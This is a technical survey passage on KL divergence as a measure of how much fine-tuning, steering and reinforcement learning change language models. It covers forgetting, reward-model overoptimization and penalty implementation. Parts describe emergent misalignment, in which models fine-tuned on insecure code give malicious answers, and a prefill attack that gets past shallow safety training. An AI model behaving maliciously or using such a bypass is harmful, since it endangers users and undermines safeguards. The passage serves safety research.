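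In one of Zhou and colleagues' models, the features for a text's topic reached half their final strength after 2% of the steps, and those for sentiment after 23%. They can't observe $s_t$ and $c_t$ directly, so they steer most strongly while an attribute's features are growing fastest. In their tests, this balanced control and text quality better than steering equally at every step.

### Where to measure the change

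Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use relative entropy to compare steering directions fairly. They measure how much each vector changes the next-token distribution after 200 neutral sentences, then compare directions at strengths where the average forward relative entropy is equal. This prevents a direction from looking better only because it changes the model's output more. But they warn that equal relative entropy on neutral text may not mean equal disruption on other tasks.

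Their results show how large the difference can be. They steered three models toward saying that they didn't know the answer to factual questions. On questions where a model had given a wrong answer that it seldom repeated when asked again, steering raised the share of "don't know" responses by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same relative entropy on neutral text raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points.

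The same vector's effect also varied widely between questions. When the models gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, steering raised the share of "don't know" responses by only 5, 4 and 2 points. The variance formula suggests a reason. Suppose a vector raises the logit of one of two options by 1. If the options were equally likely, the favored one rises to 73%, a relative entropy of 0.11 nats. If the favored one started at 0.1%, it rises to only 0.27%, a relative entropy of 0.001 nats. Steering therefore has its largest effects where the model is nearly evenly split between options, as with a borderline request that it refuses half the time. Steering's effect on encyclopedia sentences is a poor guide to its effect on such requests.

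The reference model's responses to real prompts are closer to actual use but seldom include the unusual situations that steering can lead to. The steered model's own responses include them, but the relative entropy per token can stay low even in those situations, as with the teacher that learned to stay silent.

An average also depends on which inputs are in the sample. If a vector causes problems on one kind of input that makes up 1 in 1,000 sentences, a random sample of 200 sentences has an 82% chance of containing none. Developers who worry about particular situations, such as medical questions or requests the model might or might not refuse, therefore need to test those situations separately and look at the largest changes as well as the average.

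## Does staying close in relative entropy preserve what people want preserved?

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If relative entropy is a good measure of change, models that stay close to the reference should forget less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that they do, and that reinforcement learning tends to produce such models even without a KL penalty. Later studies support part of this, but several found forgetting that relative entropy did not predict or that a KL penalty did not prevent.

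### Relative entropy as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot models on opening and closing drawers. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

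To find out what predicts the loss, they used a network small enough to train to convergence many times. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, so many different networks could do the task perfectly. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For each measure of change, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting was explained by a quadratic curve. They measured changes in outputs on the digits, not on the clothing.

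| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Relative entropy, forward direction | 96% |
| Relative entropy, reverse direction | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Squared distance between output probabilities | 56% |
| Changes in weights (three measures) | 34–58% |
| Changes in internal activations (two measures) | 52–55% |

For the language models, forward relative entropy explained 71%. The two directions did about equally well in the small network, so the table is stronger evidence for preferring relative entropy to changes in weights than for preferring one direction to the other.

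A correlation could have some other cause, so they also intervened. In the small network, they could work out which of the labels that give perfect accuracy would keep it closest to the original. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend much more on where the model ends up than on which algorithm trained it.

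Reinforcement learning ends up close to the original model because it learns from the model's own current answers, which researchers call on-policy data. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two on-policy methods with two that used fixed answers from another source. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with much less relative entropy between the trained and original models, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

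They also prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the perfectly accurate model with the least reverse relative entropy from the starting model. One condition is that the achievable models form a convex set, which is not generally true of neural networks. Real training can also end far from that model, as it did in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with random numbers.

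### Where the prediction fails

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 28 to 39 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by at most 3.4 points.

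But relative entropy predicted forgetting much less well in their experiments. Over 18 runs with their two smallest models, the correlation was 0.52, so relative entropy accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. For every model and task, reinforcement learning had the lowest relative entropy and the least forgetting. Their supervised fine-tuning used either the larger model's answers or the model's own initial answers. In four of six comparisons between these two versions, however, the one with the higher relative entropy forgot less.

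Relative entropy figures also aren't comparable across tasks. A Llama model that learned arithmetic by reinforcement learning had a relative entropy of 70.6 and lost nothing on other tasks, while a Qwen model that learned general knowledge from its own initial answers had a relative entropy of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks. Any KL budget large enough to allow the first change would also have allowed the second.

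Chen and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data itself. Their simulations with a two-peaked distribution show the difference described earlier, with supervised fine-tuning taking probability from old behavior to cover the new task and reinforcement learning mostly leaving old behavior alone. But reinforcement learning also causes forgetting if the new target is far enough away. In practice the data need not be perfectly fresh, since supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) similarly finds that robot models trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another forget little, and that supervised fine-tuning brings the forgetting back.

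Two smaller studies are harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) finds a moderate positive correlation between relative entropy and forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on another. It has only six runs for each model and task, so either result could be chance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than a supervised one, despite a larger relative entropy from the original. It also still used about 68% of the attention heads that mattered in the original model, compared with 52% for the supervised model. However, the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model and apparently recovered some of what supervised training had lost, while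 moving further from the original. This is possible because relative entropy counts every departure from the original, including helpful ones.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also finds that safety and helpfulness scores fall as fine-tuned models move away from their starting point, and that larger models lose less. Most of its runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, which is up to 30 nats over a 100-token answer.

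### A penalty on the wrong prompts

Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their results support relative entropy as a measurement but don't test whether penalizing it prevents forgetting. The evidence on that so far is discouraging. Chen and colleagues compared training with $\beta = 0.05$ and with no penalty, and found a similar balance between learning and forgetting in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports only a modest effect from the standard penalty.

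Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that the usual penalty averages over prompts from the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. They prove that if rewards on an old task vary by at most $B$ and responses have at most $H$ tokens, then

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}},$$

where $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average forward relative entropy per token on the old task's prompts, measured on text that the old model wrote. With $B = 1$ and 1,000-token responses, an average of 0.0001 nats per token guarantees that accuracy changes by at most 22 percentage points. Relative entropy on the new prompts gives no such guarantee. The two often rise together because the same weights handle both kinds of prompt, which may be why the measurements in *RL's Razor* worked.

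Luo and colleagues trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. With a KL penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 58.7% right after learning each task to 52.2% at the end of the sequence. Without the penalty, it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. The penalty reduced this model's drop in accuracy from 10.9 points to 6.5. Luo and colleagues still conclude that it fails to prevent forgetting, because it did not help consistently across their three model sizes.

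Their own method finds the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and penalizes changing them again. It ended at 67.3%, while GSPO, a recent reinforcement learning algorithm without a KL penalty, ended at 55.9%. This result is compatible with the finding in *RL's Razor* that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, because that paper measured changes across the whole network, whereas this method protects selected weights.

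An average over benchmarks can hide a large drop on one of them. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on a single subject and tested them on ten benchmarks from other areas. In the worst case, reinforcement learning on medical images cut the score for counting objects by 67%. Science and reasoning scores often improved in the same runs, so the overall average still looked good.

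A KL penalty on the training prompts did not reliably prevent such collapses. Across nine combinations of subject and model size, the largest loss on any benchmark was 36%. On InternVL3.5, a model from another family, the penalty reduced the worst loss from 57% to 26%. On Gemma 4 E2B, the worst loss was 53% with the penalty and 13% without it. Kumar and colleagues mostly ran each setting once, so chance may explain some of these differences, but a developer could not have known in advance which model the penalty would help.

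Their remedy is to measure change on 1,280 sequences of random tokens. This kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1% in all nine combinations, and with enough sequences it worked at least as well as a curated set of real images and questions. Although the random text is unrelated to any ability, the model's predictions on it shift when training changes weights that other abilities use. Kumar and colleagues prove that such text protects an ability only to the extent that it reveals the weight changes that would damage that ability. It cannot fully protect abilities close to the new task, because learning the task requires some of the changes that damage them.

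They also replaced relative entropy with a penalty that compares the average embedding of the next token under the two models, giving more weight to positions where the original model had a few plausible next tokens. On the curated set, this preserved more than relative entropy with the same weighting. Like the transport distances discussed earlier, it penalizes swaps between similar words only lightly. But it doesn't penalize changes that leave the average embedding unchanged, so it could miss some that relative entropy would detect.

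### When narrow training spreads misbehavior

The choice of prompts matters for safety too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This change was not conservative. The minimum-relative-entropy model would write insecure code when asked for code and answer everything else as before.

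In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such a narrow change by training models on bad medical advice with a KL penalty on prompts about other subjects. The penalty confined the bad advice to medicine, but the broader misbehavior returned when they removed the penalty and trained further. The penalty worked because they knew which behavior to confine and could measure change on other subjects.

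A company that lets customers fine-tune its model usually doesn't know what they will teach it. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several defenses for this situation, including a KL penalty toward a safe model and mixing in ordinary training examples. Mixing in examples that an aligned and a misaligned model predict very differently gave the best overall results.

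These two defenses are closer relatives than they may appear. If the ordinary examples are the reference model's own answers, training on them minimizes forward relative entropy on those prompts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi(y)] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) + \text{a constant}.$$

Mixing in ordinary data can therefore act as a KL penalty on prompts developers choose, and that choice may explain a good part of the method's advantage.

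### True reward against relative entropy

Developers also want a higher score to mean a better answer. The classic study of how this fails is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. They treated a large reward model's score as the true reward, in place of human judgment, and trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate the large one. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the true reward.

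The true reward usually rose at first and then fell, even while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, simple formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d).$$

The constants depend on the size of the proxy and how much data it was trained on. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the relative entropy. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the relative entropy. A limit on relative entropy therefore protects the true reward only if developers know roughly where the peak is, which requires an independent measure of quality.

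Reinforcement learning also needed far more relative entropy than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so a limit on relative entropy that suits one method can be badly wrong for the other.

Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning. At a given relative entropy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not, measurably, the true reward. It mainly kept the model from moving as far, much as stopping training early would have. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

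In later work, a KL penalty worked somewhat better as part of a larger defense against over-optimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) used a small KL penalty while optimizing a cautious combination of scores from several reward models. This prevented over-optimization in their reinforcement learning runs without reducing performance. A KL penalty also did well in Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, described earlier, but they chose its strength using the true reward, so early stopping might have worked as well.

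*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found a similar decline even without a separate reward model, in DPO and related methods that build the KL penalty into their objective. The heavy-tailed rewards discussed earlier are an extreme case, in which the proxy reward can rise without limit while relative entropy stays near zero.

### A few decisive tokens

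Two models can have the same total relative entropy from the reference and spread it very differently over a response. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, examined this spread in 32-billion-parameter models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each trained model with the original at every token of the trained model's responses. Unlike relative entropy, this measure cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, at any token.

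One model was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly restrictive recipe, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger changes. Training left more than 98% of positions almost unchanged in the SimpleRL model and more than 83% in the DAPO model. Changes were largest near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

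To see whether the changed positions mattered, Meng and colleagues let one model write and had the other choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly, up to a fixed number of times. These are the results on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition:

| Training | Model that writes | Model that steps in | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Original | Trained | 38 (3.9%) | from 8% to over 25% |
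| SimpleRL | Trained | Original | 29 (5.0%) | from 26% to about 8% |
| DAPO | Original | Trained | 280 (7.8%) | from 8% to over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | Original | 173 (10.1%) | from 45% to about 8% |

Replacing a few dozen tokens was therefore enough to give the original model the whole benefit of SimpleRL, or to remove that benefit from the trained model. Most of the original model's substitutes looked reasonable, and some were interchangeable, to a human reader, with the tokens they replaced. Training also mostly promoted tokens that were already likely. Where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL.

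This is a conservative change in an appealing sense, because the model still writes almost every token as before. But when so few tokens change, the average relative entropy per token is nearly useless as a sign of what has changed. If all the change is at 4% of positions, an average of 0.01 nats per token means an average of 0.25 nats at those positions. Harmless rewording throughout the text could produce the same overall average. And if a few dozen well-placed tokens can triple a model's accuracy, a similar number could presumably do comparable damage.

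Safety training is an example of a change that people would rather were less concentrated. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with the models they came from. On harmful requests, most of the relative entropy was in the first few tokens, where the model starts to refuse or comply. An attacker who supplies the first words of a compliant answer can get past the safety training, because the model then mostly continues as it would have before that training.

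Minimizing relative entropy penalizes this shallowness only slightly. Suppose a reference model begins by refusing a harmful request 20% of the time and, when it begins by complying, turns back once in 1,000 times. Developers want at least 99% of responses to end safely. The minimum-relative-entropy model multiplies the odds of a safe ending by about 394 at every point in the response, so it turns back 28% of the time even after a compliant opening. A shallow model that meets the same target by changing only the opening still turns back once in 1,000 times. Its relative entropy from the reference is 1.540 nats, compared with the minimum of 1.536.

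The difference is so small because both models rarely start to comply, and relative entropy gives little weight to situations the new model rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning misses these situations too, because a model that always opens with a refusal produces no examples of starting to comply and then turning back. Qi and colleagues supplied such examples by training on responses that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal, which made the model much harder to attack in this way. They also proposed limiting how far later fine-tuning can change the first few tokens, where the existing protection is. This is a KL-like penalty whose strength depends on position, and it works because the developers already know which positions matter.

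### What the code penalizes

Some common ways of coding the KL penalty, as noted earlier, do not optimize the stated objective. At each token, let $\rho$ be the probability under the reference model divided by the probability under the new one. Developers usually estimate relative entropy with one of two formulas:

$$k_1 = -\log\rho,\qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

On text from the new model, both have the correct average. The second is never negative and is usually less noisy. Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces by following its gradient. These choices give four different penalties, which Shah and colleagues tested by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics:

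| Estimate | Where it goes | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Correct for sequence-level KL | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | Wrong | Collapse |
| $k_3$ | Loss | Forward relative entropy at each token | Stable, but weaker models |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the gradient is zero on average because the estimate is differentiated on fixed text. Changing the model changes both the estimate for a given text and which texts the model writes. Differentiating on fixed text captures only the first effect, which averages to zero for $k_1$.

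The last row is the standard form in GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. Its gradient at each position is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\rho\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

Developers who think they are penalizing the reverse direction are therefore penalizing the forward direction, one token at a time. By the earlier calculations, this does less to keep rare, high-scoring responses rare. But the gradient leaves out how early tokens affect which positions come later, so it does not push the model to avoid subjects where it would have to change a lot.

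With $\beta = 0.05$, a Qwen model trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored 64.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 61.3% for $k_3$ in the loss. On college physics, which it had not trained on, the scores were 50.8% and 42.9%. For a Llama model, the advantage was larger in mathematics than outside it. Studies that report little benefit from "the KL penalty" in GRPO may therefore have tested the weaker version, $k_3$ in the loss, and the correct version, $k_1$ in the reward, might protect old abilities better. That isn't assured, because the correct version still measures change only on the training prompts.

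### Keeping, resetting or dropping the penalty

Most RLHF still uses a KL penalty, but practice is more divided when models are trained on mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answers. Luo and colleagues note that recent methods such as DAPO and GSPO drop the penalty to let models learn more. The DAPO paper argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so holding it there makes little sense. Dropping the penalty also saves computing time. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, GRPO with a KL penalty took 37% longer per step than GSPO without one.

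Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. This does little to protect the original model's behavior, because small changes can add up across resets. For its later V3.2 model, DeepSeek used a corrected estimate of relative entropy and varied the penalty's strength by type of task, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

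The penalty can also be worth keeping because it stabilizes training, a benefit unrelated to conservatism. To save time, large training runs often train the model on responses that a slightly older version of it wrote. When Shah and colleagues used responses from up to ten versions back, training without a penalty became unstable. A very weak penalty, with $\beta = 0.005$, kept training stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, even though neither gives the correct gradient when the responses are out of date.
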